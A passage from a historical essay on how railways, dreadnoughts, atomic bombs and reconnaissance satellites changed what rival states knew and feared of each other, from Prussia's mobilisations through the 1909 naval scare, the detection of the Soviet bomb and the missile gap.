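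In a second, more direct test, they compared countries by how much railway track each had in a given year, and found that more track went with a larger share of the population under arms. Once they took track into account, the date 1859 no longer made a statistically significant difference, as one would expect if railways had caused the difference. Research they cite on railway ownership indicates that governments expecting war tended to take over existing lines and influence routes but, with a few exceptions, did not build more track. This makes it less likely that the link arose because governments that wanted big armies built railways for that purpose. They also find signs that railways had more effect in countries with higher literacy, which they use as a rough measure of nationalism. Most plausibly, railways removed a limit on the size of armies, but governments also needed other things,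 such as willing or obedient conscripts, to raise larger ones.

Larger armies made war more expensive, which in Fearon's model should make settlement easier. However, railways also increased the reward for mobilising first.

### The race to the frontier

The number of separate railway lines to the frontier was crucial. Suppose an army needs 900 trains to bring its men, horses and guns to the border, and each line can carry 18 trains a day. The army arrives in about five and a half days with nine lines, but takes twelve and a half with four. For a week, the country with nine lines has its whole army in place while only part of its rival's has arrived.

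Prussia was the first to exploit this on a large scale. When it fought Austria in 1866, it had five railway lines to the theatre of war against Austria's one. Prussia moved 197,000 men and 55,000 horses by rail, according to *Artificial Intelligence's Martial Turn* (Zeng, 2025). In 1870 Prussia and its German allies had nine lines to the French frontier against France's four. France also had no proper plan for using its lines, and many of its reservists had to cross the country to collect their equipment before joining their regiments. The French emperor surrendered at Sedan about six weeks after declaring war.

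Every general staff in Europe learned from these victories that a slow mobilisation could lose a war. By 1913 France had sixteen lines to the frontier and Germany thirteen, according to David Stevenson's figures, cited by Zeng. Neither could expect to win just by arriving first, as Prussia had, but a late arrival could still mean defeat. Once both armies were in place, Zeng observes, railways helped the defender by bringing reinforcements to threatened sectors and keeping enormous armies supplied in their trenches.

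A.J.P. Taylor argued that this system caused the First World War, which he called "war by timetable". Germany expected to fight both France and Russia, and planned to defeat France first, while Russia was still mobilising. The plan required German troops to seize the Belgian railway junction at Liège within days, so for Germany mobilising meant invading. Once Russia began to mobilise on 30 July, each day Germany waited left it less time to defeat France. On 1 August the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, and asked to send the whole army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him this was impossible because a deployment of that size took a year to plan.

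The railway timetables that limited Germany's leaders in 1914 reflected a recent and deliberate choice by the general staff. Until 1913 it had also kept a plan for sending most of the army east, but then it stopped updating it. The general who ran the railway section in 1914 was offended by Moltke's answer and later wrote a book to show that his trains could have moved the army east. The fate of the eastern plan supports the historians Gavin cites, who blame political choices for the war. The timetables did narrow the choices in the last few days of the crisis, but it is much harder to show that they would have prevented governments that wanted peace from keeping it.

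Railways may have mattered more through what people expected of them. Russia was using French loans to build lines towards its western border, and German planners expected that by about 1917 it would be able to mobilise too fast for their war plan to work. According to a later account by the German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, Moltke told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight before Russia finished arming. This is close to a textbook commitment problem, because Russia could not credibly promise to leave its new railways unused. The German army could also read about the loans in the newspapers. Fear of such a slow, visible change can make war attractive even if mobilisation timetables don't force a state to fight.

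### The naval scare of 1909

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship driven by steam turbines and armed almost entirely with heavy guns. It was so much better than older battleships that navies began to count only ships of its type, and Britain's lead in older ships lost much of its value. Germany was building dreadnoughts on a timetable fixed by law, so the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, could work out how many Germany would have in any year. In late 1908 Britain received reports that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of that timetable.

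Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes British fears that Germany was building dreadnoughts faster than its published schedule. On that schedule, Germany would have no more than 13 by the spring of 1912. If the reports were true, it seemed likely to have 17 and might have 21, while Britain expected to have 18. The previous year's British budget had included only two new dreadnoughts, and the opposition and much of the press now demanded eight, with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill fought the increase in cabinet, but after months of argument the government agreed to four ships and then to four more.

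By the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts, seven fewer than the Admiralty had thought likely and three fewer than it had expected before the 1909 naval scare.

The reports were nevertheless accurate. In March 1909 the head of the German navy, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, admitted to the German parliament that two shipyards had been promised contracts the previous autumn, months before the proper date. But the British misjudged how soon the ships would be ready. Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, thought that ships begun early could be ready in little more than two years, which meant around the beginning of 1911, counting from November 1908. The German contracts allowed 36 months from 1 April 1909, which meant April 1912. The early orders account for only about five of the fifteen months between those dates. The other ten come from underestimating Germany's building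 time, which was actually three years or more.

Lloyd George dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip", and some historians have suspected the Admiralty of using the scare to get a bigger budget. Seligmann makes a strong case that the Admiralty believed what it said, though it could have been sincere and still shown poor judgement. The minister in charge, Reginald McKenna, had come to the post as a critic of naval spending and was ready to resign over the eight ships. An Admiralty handbook of 1913, written for internal use long after the scare died down, still recorded that the yards had received the two contracts early.

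### Hulls, budgets and intentions

Britain had no secret service until the end of 1909, and the navy's budget for secret work was £500 a year. Most of what the navy knew about the German fleet came from open sources, including German naval laws, parliamentary debates, technical journals and newspaper notices of launches. In October 1908, a Berlin newspaper carried the first public report of the early contracts. The naval attaché, an officer at the British embassy in Berlin, also toured the shipyards and reported what he saw.

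Even the arms maker Krupp let foreign officers tour its works at Essen, perhaps in the hope of orders. These visits mattered because gun turrets took longer to make than any other part of a dreadnought, and Krupp supplied the guns. In August 1907 the attaché, Philip Dumas, learned that Krupp was building two new workshops, each with a floor of 22,000 square metres, for German orders alone. Slade calculated from such reports in July 1908 that Germany could soon lay down eight or nine battleships a year, while the Admiralty put Britain's maximum at six.

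This caused no panic at the time, because no one had evidence that Germany meant to use the capacity. The early contracts seemed to provide that evidence. The new attaché, Herbert Heath, asked to visit the Schichau yard at Danzig, where one of the suspect ships was on order, but was repeatedly refused. The Admiralty then turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms company Vickers. When Schichau turned him away too, in early 1909, he walked out onto the frozen water in front of the yard and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour, for the second half of 1909. That was about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

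The Admiralty made some effort to allow for bias. When H.H. Mulliner, manager of a British ordnance company, sent a warning about Krupp in 1906, a senior officer wrote that he would like it confirmed by "an unprejudiced source". The Admiralty trusted Dawson more, although his company, Vickers, also stood to gain from a larger navy. But Dawson's main observations agreed with those of Heath and of a visiting Argentine commission, and Tirpitz confirmed the most important one.

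Visitors could not easily see why German ships took so long to build. The German navy kept changing designs after work had started, and parts failed inspections or were inspected late. A single combine made almost all the armour plate and rarely delivered on time. British officers saw large, modern, well-run factories and assumed that these would produce ships quickly. The evidence of these problems was in correspondence between the navy and its suppliers, so even honest and careful observers who toured the factories tended to overestimate German industry.

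Intentions were even harder to observe. Dumas later said that in August 1908 he had told Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, that the Germans were starting ships early almost entirely for business reasons, to keep men employed in a slump. In a letter written ten days after their conversation, Fisher mentioned a report of an extra ship "to take advantage of slackness of work in German dockyards", which suggests that Dumas remembered correctly. So the Admiralty seems to have had a harmless explanation from its own attaché months before the panic. In March 1909 Tirpitz gave much the same explanation, adding that he had wanted a better price.

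By then few people in London believed him. He had always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, and now it turned out that he had. "The fact is we must have a large margin against lying!" Fisher wrote to a royal secretary. Gerald Spicer, a clerk at the Foreign Office, was more polite, but he too thought German statements mattered less than "what they can do when the need arises". Palmerston had judged the French steamers of 1845 by the same test.

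## What did the atomic bomb change between rival states?

Palmerston and the Admiralty could send someone to count French steamers and German hulls, but the Americans who feared a German atomic bomb in 1942 had almost nothing to count. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence on German work and assumed that German physicists were as good as his own. He was right about the physics, but the Germans judged a bomb too large an effort for a country at war, and at about the time he wrote they decided not to make it a priority.

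### Fear of a German bomb

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not making progress toward a bomb. The British had a spy at a German scientific publisher, and they could follow the physicist Werner Heisenberg's movements so easily that he was probably not running a secret industrial programme. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he refused to rule it out. Nobody had seen a German bomb factory, which could mean either that none existed or that the Germans had hidden it well.

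Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe looking for German nuclear research. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the team found papers that Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes a passage in which he pointed out that this was eight months before the first American test. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the German scientists and their uranium.

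Work on the bomb continued because its purpose had changed. The United States was still at war with Japan, had spent a fortune on the bomb and was close to having one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear there was no German bomb to deter. He later recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This is one man's memory of a conversation, but Alsos was already working against the Soviet Union by the end of the war. Its members entered a German town the night before Soviet troops were due to occupy it and removed a large stock of radium without telling the Soviets.

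### What Moscow knew

The Soviets knew much more about the American project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and other spies confirmed parts of it. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon, Stalin showed little interest because he already knew. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified American documents, reports that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

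American analysts didn't know how much Moscow had learned from spying. In July 1950, five months after the British arrested Fuchs, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) office that estimated Soviet progress still believed the spying had brought no benefit, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

Stalin learned from his spies that an atomic bomb would work and roughly how to build one. This made it easier for him to catch up with the Americans and gave him no reason to settle with them.

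### Four years of monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it had few of them. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives official totals for each year. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher totals.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
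| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The gap may partly reflect what each source counts as a bomb, since the early weapons were stored as separate parts and none was fully assembled in early 1947. On either count, the United States had too few bombs in the first years to destroy a country the size of the Soviet Union, and it had few aircraft able to carry them. The B-29 bombers that Truman sent to Britain during the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 had not been modified to carry atomic bombs.

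Officials kept the size of the stockpile so secret that in April 1947 they told Truman the figure aloud instead of writing it in their report. The secrecy concealed how weak the American arsenal was, whereas Peel may have been concealing strength when he kept silent in 1845. But the monopoly didn't make Stalin noticeably more cooperative. He publicly dismissed the bomb as something to frighten people with weak nerves, consolidated his control of Eastern Europe, rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded Berlin.

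Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking sooner rather than later. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. They were describing a commitment problem, since nothing could hold Stalin to a promise made in 1946 once he had a bomb. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and Truman's government disowned the speech.

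The obvious objection to preventive war was military. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe. In the two-year version of Fearon's model, a declining state that puts its present chance of winning at 0.6 prefers war only if it expects that chance to fall below 0.2. The Americans had no good reason to expect so large a fall from a few Soviet bombs.

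American leaders had other reasons not to start a preventive war. NSC 68, a review of American strategy from April 1950, rejected the idea partly on the grounds that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. For most of the American nuclear monopoly, leaders also did not expect it to end soon. A government that expected to keep its advantage until 1953 did not need to decide in 1949 whether to attack, so the mistaken estimates of Soviet progress may have helped to keep the peace.

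### Why the estimates were wrong

In October 1946 CIA analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years they made this estimate narrower but less accurate. In July 1948 the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Steury found the same dates in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

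The analysts relied mainly on evidence about uranium supplies. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the known high-grade ore, some of it more than half uranium. Soviet ore often contained only one or two per cent, and pre-war geological surveys suggested there wasn't much of it. The analysts therefore discounted better evidence from a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. From late 1946 the source reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much. The whole United States made three to five tons of calcium a year.

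The amount of calcium implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts noticed that this was enough for two large plutonium reactors, but decided that such a project was impossible because they believed the Soviet Union didn't have the ore. In fact, Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

The analysts also based their estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb on how long the American project had taken, although Soviet scientists already knew that a bomb could work. British naval officers had made the opposite mistake about German shipyards before 1909.

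### Alert 112

The United States found out about the Soviet test only because a few officials had prepared to detect it before most experts thought there would be anything to find. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then army chief of staff, gave the air force the job of detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. During the American tests of spring 1948, aircraft carrying filter papers collected debris from the bombs. Weather planes then began carrying the papers on regular flights around the edge of the Soviet Union. The crews had orders to change the paper every three hours but did not know why.

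The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949. On 3 September a WB-29, the weather version of the B-29 bomber, flew from Japan to Alaska. Technicians there measured 85 radioactive counts a minute on one of its filter papers, well above the alert threshold of 50. The next paper showed 153. Northrup and Rock, who wrote an insiders' history of the detection programme for the CIA's journal, report that the news reached the Washington analysis centre that Saturday evening, during a holiday weekend. A chart from a briefing the day before still gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet bomb.

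It was the system's 112th alert. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the first 111, so the staff were cautious. They sent up more aircraft, which collected over 500 radioactive samples between Guam, the North Pole and the British Isles. When the cloud drifted towards Scotland, the British also sampled it from the air. On 9 September Hillenkoetter told Truman about "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific. According to Foreign Policy, American intelligence could not yet be sure what had happened.

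Chemists could date the debris because fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms, leaves a mixture of radioactive substances that decay at different known rates. The proportions of these substances show how long ago the fission took place. As a simplified example, suppose an explosion produces equal amounts of two substances, one of which halves every four days while the other barely changes. A sample with eight times as much of the second as of the first is twelve days old. Chemists at Tracerlab, an air force contractor, and at Los Alamos used this method to date the fission to late August, and meteorologists traced the winds back to the Soviet Union. The chemists could also tell that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a layer of uranium. The navy had been collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington for the same purpose, and *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart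 and Blifford, 1996) describes what navy scientists extracted from it.

The remaining doubt was whether the debris came from an accident at a Soviet reactor. The air force asked Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, to chair a panel that included Robert Oppenheimer, the former head of Los Alamos. The panel concluded that the debris was consistent with a bomb much like the one the Americans had tested in 1945. Scientists later confirmed this from the plutonium in the Alaskan rainwater. Yet on 20 September CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. A few days earlier, the Pentagon's research board had ordered the detection programme to stop spending, an order its chairman had to reverse.

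On 23 September officials met at the White House to discuss when to announce the Soviet test. Some wanted a few more days for chemical analysis. According to Northrup and Rock, a caller then warned that a rumour of the test would be public within the hour. History News Network says the White House wanted to announce the test before the Kremlin could boast about it. Both may be true, since the rumour may have affected only the timing of the announcement. Truman (1949) announced in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* that "within recent weeks an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." He called it an explosion, not a bomb, and in January 1953, just after leaving office, he told a reporter he still wasn't convinced that the Russians had a working weapon.

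### What a test gives away

Stalin had wanted to keep the test secret so that the Americans would have no reason to speed up their own programme. He probably had no idea that they could detect it. His government did not admit to the test and tried to give the impression that it had had the bomb since 1947. Burr reports that the Soviets later learned how the Americans had detected the test from spies at the British embassy in Washington.

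A state cannot easily test an atomic bomb in the open air without leaving evidence that a rival can collect thousands of miles away. This is unusual for a weapon. A new German gun or a change in mobilisation plans left no such trace. The evidence is also hard to fake, and a state can use it without trusting its rival. Because the aircraft that collected it stayed outside Soviet airspace, this monitoring avoided Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

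The debris gave no advance warning and did not show how many bombs Stalin had. Within weeks of the announcement, air force intelligence judged that Soviet aircraft could bomb the north-western United States and return home. But the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

Truman's statement made a private discovery common knowledge, but the immediate results were not peaceful. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, and in April NSC 68 called for a vast increase in military spending. The American stockpile passed 1,000 bombs in 1953. The Soviet bomb also seems to have made Stalin bolder. According to Burr, it contributed to his decision to support North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950, though the communist victory in China probably mattered too.

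### Brodie, Jervis and the nuclear revolution

In 1946, long before either superpower could destroy the other, the American strategist Bernard Brodie described what would follow when both could. In *The Absolute Weapon*, which he edited, he argued that there was no adequate defence against atomic bombs, because even a few that got through would destroy a city each. A larger stockpile would also matter less than a larger fleet of battleships had. If 2,000 bombs are enough to ruin a country, an enemy with 6,000 is not much more dangerous than one with 2,000. A government's first priority should therefore be to make sure it could retaliate after an attack. Brodie wrote that the military's chief purpose had so far been to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

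When he wrote this, the United States had fewer than a dozen bombs and no one else had any. He was forecasting conditions that took more than a decade to develop.

The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the argument in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that when both sides have secure second-strike forces, neither can protect its people by defeating the enemy's army, as governments could once hope to do. The loser can still destroy the winner, so full-scale war is irrational for both. Jervis therefore expected that great powers would not fight each other, that crises would be rare, and that a country defending what it already had would usually outlast one trying to take it.

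Leaders can be deterred without being certain that a war would turn nuclear. In Fearon's terms, a one-in-ten risk of losing everything may make the expected losses from fighting greater than anything a state could gain. But the argument holds only if nuclear forces can survive an attack, so it fits the early 1950s badly, when Soviet bombers were few and exposed. Jervis also acknowledged that neither superpower acted as if it accepted his argument. Both kept buying weapons for attacking the other's nuclear forces, which would be pointless if retaliation were certain. Either the two governments misunderstood their own situation, as Jervis thought, or their forces were less secure than the theory requires.

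### Counting wars that did not happen

No two nuclear-armed great powers have fought a full-scale war with each other, but how far the bomb explains this is less clear. Steward, in *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence*, calculates that nuclear-armed states took part in 19.8 per cent of the world's wars after 1946, although they made up an average of only 3.75 per cent of its countries. They were on opposite sides in only one of those wars, the Kargil conflict of 1999, a limited fight between India and Pakistan in the mountains of Kashmir. Nuclear-armed states have therefore fought often but mostly avoided fighting each other. Their wealth, their trade with one another and their memory of the Second World War may also help explain this.

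Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tried to separate the bomb's effect on war from other causes. Using data on pairs of states in each year, he ran a regression that compared the odds of war for pairs with and without nuclear weapons, holding other characteristics of the pair constant. He found that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other than two states without the bomb. When only one state had the bomb, the odds of war rose.

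Rauchhaus did not count Kargil as a war, so his data contained no wars between nuclear-armed states. A ratio with zero on one side is infinite, and a standard regression on such data can produce an enormous number that means very little. Steward gives the estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval as 893,000 to 8,531,000, which looks narrow only because the method does not account for the absence of wars.

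Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, returned to the problem using Firth logistic regression, a method designed for events that are rare or absent. In the simplest case, it amounts to adding half a war and half a year of peace to each group. In an invented example, ordinary pairs of states fought 100 wars in 100,000 years of observation and nuclear pairs fought none in 1,000. After the correction, ordinary pairs have about twice the odds of war that nuclear pairs have. If nuclear pairs had fought one war, ordinary pairs would have about two-thirds of the nuclear pairs' odds.

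When Bell and Miller left out the Kargil conflict, they estimated that pairs of states without the bomb were 1.6 times as likely to go to war as nuclear pairs, with an interval from 0.09 to 30. When they included it, the estimate fell to 0.47 times, with an interval from 0.08 to 3. Such data usually count a conflict as a war if it caused at least 1,000 deaths in battle, and Steward notes that about 100 deaths decided whether Kargil qualified.

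Bell and Miller concluded that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight. This is a fair criticism of Rauchhaus, but it isn't evidence that the bomb does not deter, because an interval that runs up to 30 leaves room for a very large effect. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalyses the same data and objects to counting every pair of states in the world, since most pairs have no quarrel and no means of reaching each other. It finds a robust deterrent effect using methods that allow for differences between pairs. Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, argue that nuclear crises are too rare and uncertain for firm inferences. They tentatively find that having an arsenal that can survive an attack helps a state more in a crisis than having the larger arsenal, as Brodie would have predicted.

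### War at a lower level

If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a smaller, conventional one. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox, and Rauchhaus reads his results as support for it. Trager's model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024) points the same way. In his model, conventional war becomes much less likely if one state has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, presumably because even a small war could set off the strike. A secure balance would then prevent nuclear war but still allow smaller wars.

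Bell and Miller found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and other pairs in low-level conflict. Atwell and Logan (2026) think studies have disagreed because they left out indirect conflicts. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, they find that nuclear-armed pairs are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. In Korea, for example, silence by the Soviet and American governments helped keep such a conflict limited. From November 1950, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots there in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew but kept quiet because they feared the public would demand retaliation.

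South Asia is the hardest test of the paradox. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, fought at Kargil the following year, and had armed crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. Sood (2026) is certain that nuclear deterrence helped keep these conflicts from becoming full-scale war. But the weapons did not end the rivalry, and each crisis was another chance for a mistake.

### Crises and false alarms

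The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-known near miss. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and President Kennedy blockaded the island while several advisers urged him to invade. Both leaders wanted to avoid war, as Jervis's argument predicts, and they reached a deal. But Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. The Americans planning one did not know the warheads were there, so the weapons could not deter them. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned of the warheads only in 1992.

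Other dangers came from machines. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the American air defence command, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably confused the sensors. War may not have been close in either case, since several more people would have had to make the wrong decision. But leaders did not avoid war in these cases by weighing its consequences, so deterrence theory explains little about them.

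Steward argues that the record is consistent with a nuclear war about once a century. If the chance of one were 1 per cent every year, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one in the 77 years since the Soviet test. He counts three crises in which nuclear war was a serious possibility: Cuba, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and Kargil. Even if each had carried a one-in-five risk, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all three would have been slightly above 50 per cent.

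## What did spaceflight change in what rival states knew of each other?

In the 1950s the Soviet Union knew much more about American forces than the United States knew about Soviet ones. Soviet officials could learn about American bomber bases from newspapers and congressional hearings. The Soviet government closed most of its territory to foreigners and published almost nothing about its forces, so Americans trying to count its missiles were worse off than the attachés who toured German shipyards before 1909. Spaceflight at first only made Americans more afraid, but it eventually gave them a way to count the missiles.

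### Sputnik

In late August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The CIA's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (1957), dated 18 September, concluded that flight tests had probably taken place. But the foreign press paid the announcement little attention, according to Barnhart's *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (2022).

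On 4 October Soviet engineers used the same type of rocket to put Sputnik into orbit. The satellite was slightly larger than a basketball and circled the Earth about every 100 minutes (Ryan and Keeley, *Sputnik and US Intelligence*). American officials learned almost nothing new about Soviet missiles from the launch. But people everywhere could pick up the beeps on their own radios, and anyone who heard them knew that millions of others had too. Sputnik made Soviet progress common knowledge, which the TASS announcement had failed to do.

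President Eisenhower insisted that Sputnik posed "no additional threat", since American bombers could still destroy the Soviet Union. He had been warned about the likely reaction. In 1946 the research group RAND had predicted that a Soviet satellite would have repercussions comparable to those of the atomic bomb, and in 1955 the CIA expected "incalculable prestige" for the first nation to launch one. The US Army could have launched a satellite in 1956, but Eisenhower chose a slower project, based on a navy research rocket, because it looked more scientific and he did not want to seem to be militarising space.

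Barnhart adds that the scientific satellite was also meant to help establish a right to fly over other countries before the United States launched the spy satellites it was secretly developing. The Soviets then set that precedent themselves when they flew Sputnik over dozens of countries without asking permission. The first American satellite followed about four months later.

### The missile gap

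ICBMs worried American planners because most American nuclear weapons were on bombers at a small number of bases. With enough missiles, the Soviet Union might destroy many of the bombers on the ground, as in the example of the ten airfields.

In December 1957 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to 10 prototype ICBMs ready at some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959. Their estimate, since declassified (CIA 1957), was that it could have 100 about a year later and 500 two or three years after the first missiles. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* put the date for 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962. A retrospective CIA study (1975) treats this estimate as the start of the "missile gap" controversy.

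The analysts had estimated what the Soviet Union could do if it gave the programme very high priority, which is easy to mistake for a forecast of what it would do. John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, compared the early estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. He noted that by 1959 the analysts thought Soviet progress had been slower than expected, but they still credited the Soviet Union with ten operational missiles that year.

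*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that in 1960 US intelligence agencies disagreed by a factor of four about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have ready in mid-1961. A 1961 memorandum published by the State Department cites the estimate from that June and describes it as probably too high.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
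| December 1957 | More than 100, perhaps 500 |
| 1960 | 50 (army and navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (air force) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (air force: about 50) |

The Americans could detect test launches from outside the Soviet Union, but even these were ambiguous. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) lists 39 launching operations from the test range at Tyuratam between January and mid-September 1961. Thirteen involved either first-generation ICBMs or space vehicles that used essentially the same equipment.

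Test launches also show little about how many missiles a country will deploy. The analysts mostly reasoned from what Soviet industry could produce, as Captain Slade had reasoned from Krupp's new workshops. They judged the missiles' accuracy partly by "US analogy", as they admitted in another National Intelligence Estimate in the State Department's collection.

Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Eisenhower had reason to doubt this, because American U-2 spy planes had been photographing parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding large numbers of ICBMs. But the planes had covered too little of the country to settle the question, and he couldn't discuss secret and illegal flights in public. Like Peel in 1845, he had to ask people to trust him. Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, which ended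 the flights over Soviet territory. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in that year's presidential election.

### Film from orbit

By then the CIA and the air force were trying to photograph the Soviet Union from a satellite, Corona. Its camera exposed a long strip of film, which wound into a capsule. The capsule separated, fell back through the atmosphere and opened a parachute, and an aircraft caught it in mid-air over the Pacific. By the CIA's count, the first 13 missions failed. The 13th returned its capsule safely, but the capsule contained no film because the satellite had no camera.

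The next satellite went up on 18 August 1960, and the air force caught its capsule the next day. The 20 pounds of film covered more than 1,650,000 square miles of Soviet territory, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Corona*. That was about a fifth of the country and more than all the U-2 flights combined had photographed.

Early satellite cameras could show only objects at least 35 to 40 feet across (*Corona Comes in From the Cold*, Air & Space Forces Magazine), so analysts had to recognise a missile base by its layout. They learned what to look for from the launch sites at Soviet test ranges, which closely resembled the bases in the field. They paid particular attention to railway lines, because the first Soviet ICBM was too large to move far by road.

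In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) reproduces much of their reasoning. The agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBM bases were most likely, and had identified five confirmed or possible complexes. Two were in places nobody had suspected, and many suspected places had no missiles.

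Although the search was incomplete, a rough calculation shows that the photographs made the large forecasts very hard to believe. The analysts assumed that new complexes would have eight launchers each, so the 200 missiles the air force had forecast would need 25 complexes. A search that covered half the likely areas, and so had an even chance of finding each complex, should find 12 or 13 of them, and would find five or fewer only about once in 500 searches. But the air force's revised figure of 50 launchers would need only about six complexes. A search that found five would be consistent with that, so the photographs didn't settle the smaller disagreement.

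The true number was even lower. American analysts later concluded that the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM at only one complex, with four launchers, according to an estimate published by the State Department. The missile was reliable but cumbersome, and around 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better one. The CIA's 1975 study credits spies and intercepted communications, as well as Corona, with helping to correct the estimate.

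The same September estimate was less reassuring for Europe. It put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of America's NATO allies.

### Telling Moscow what Washington knew

Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defence, told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 he and his colleagues had decided that the missile gap was "in our favor". The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, mentioned this informally to reporters, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on the opposite claim.

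On 21 October Gilpatric said it deliberately, in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. The CIA has since released the speech as *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric* (1961). According to the text printed by Time, he claimed that after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could still retaliate with a force "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first". American officials also gave detailed briefings to NATO governments, including some they knew Soviet agents had penetrated.

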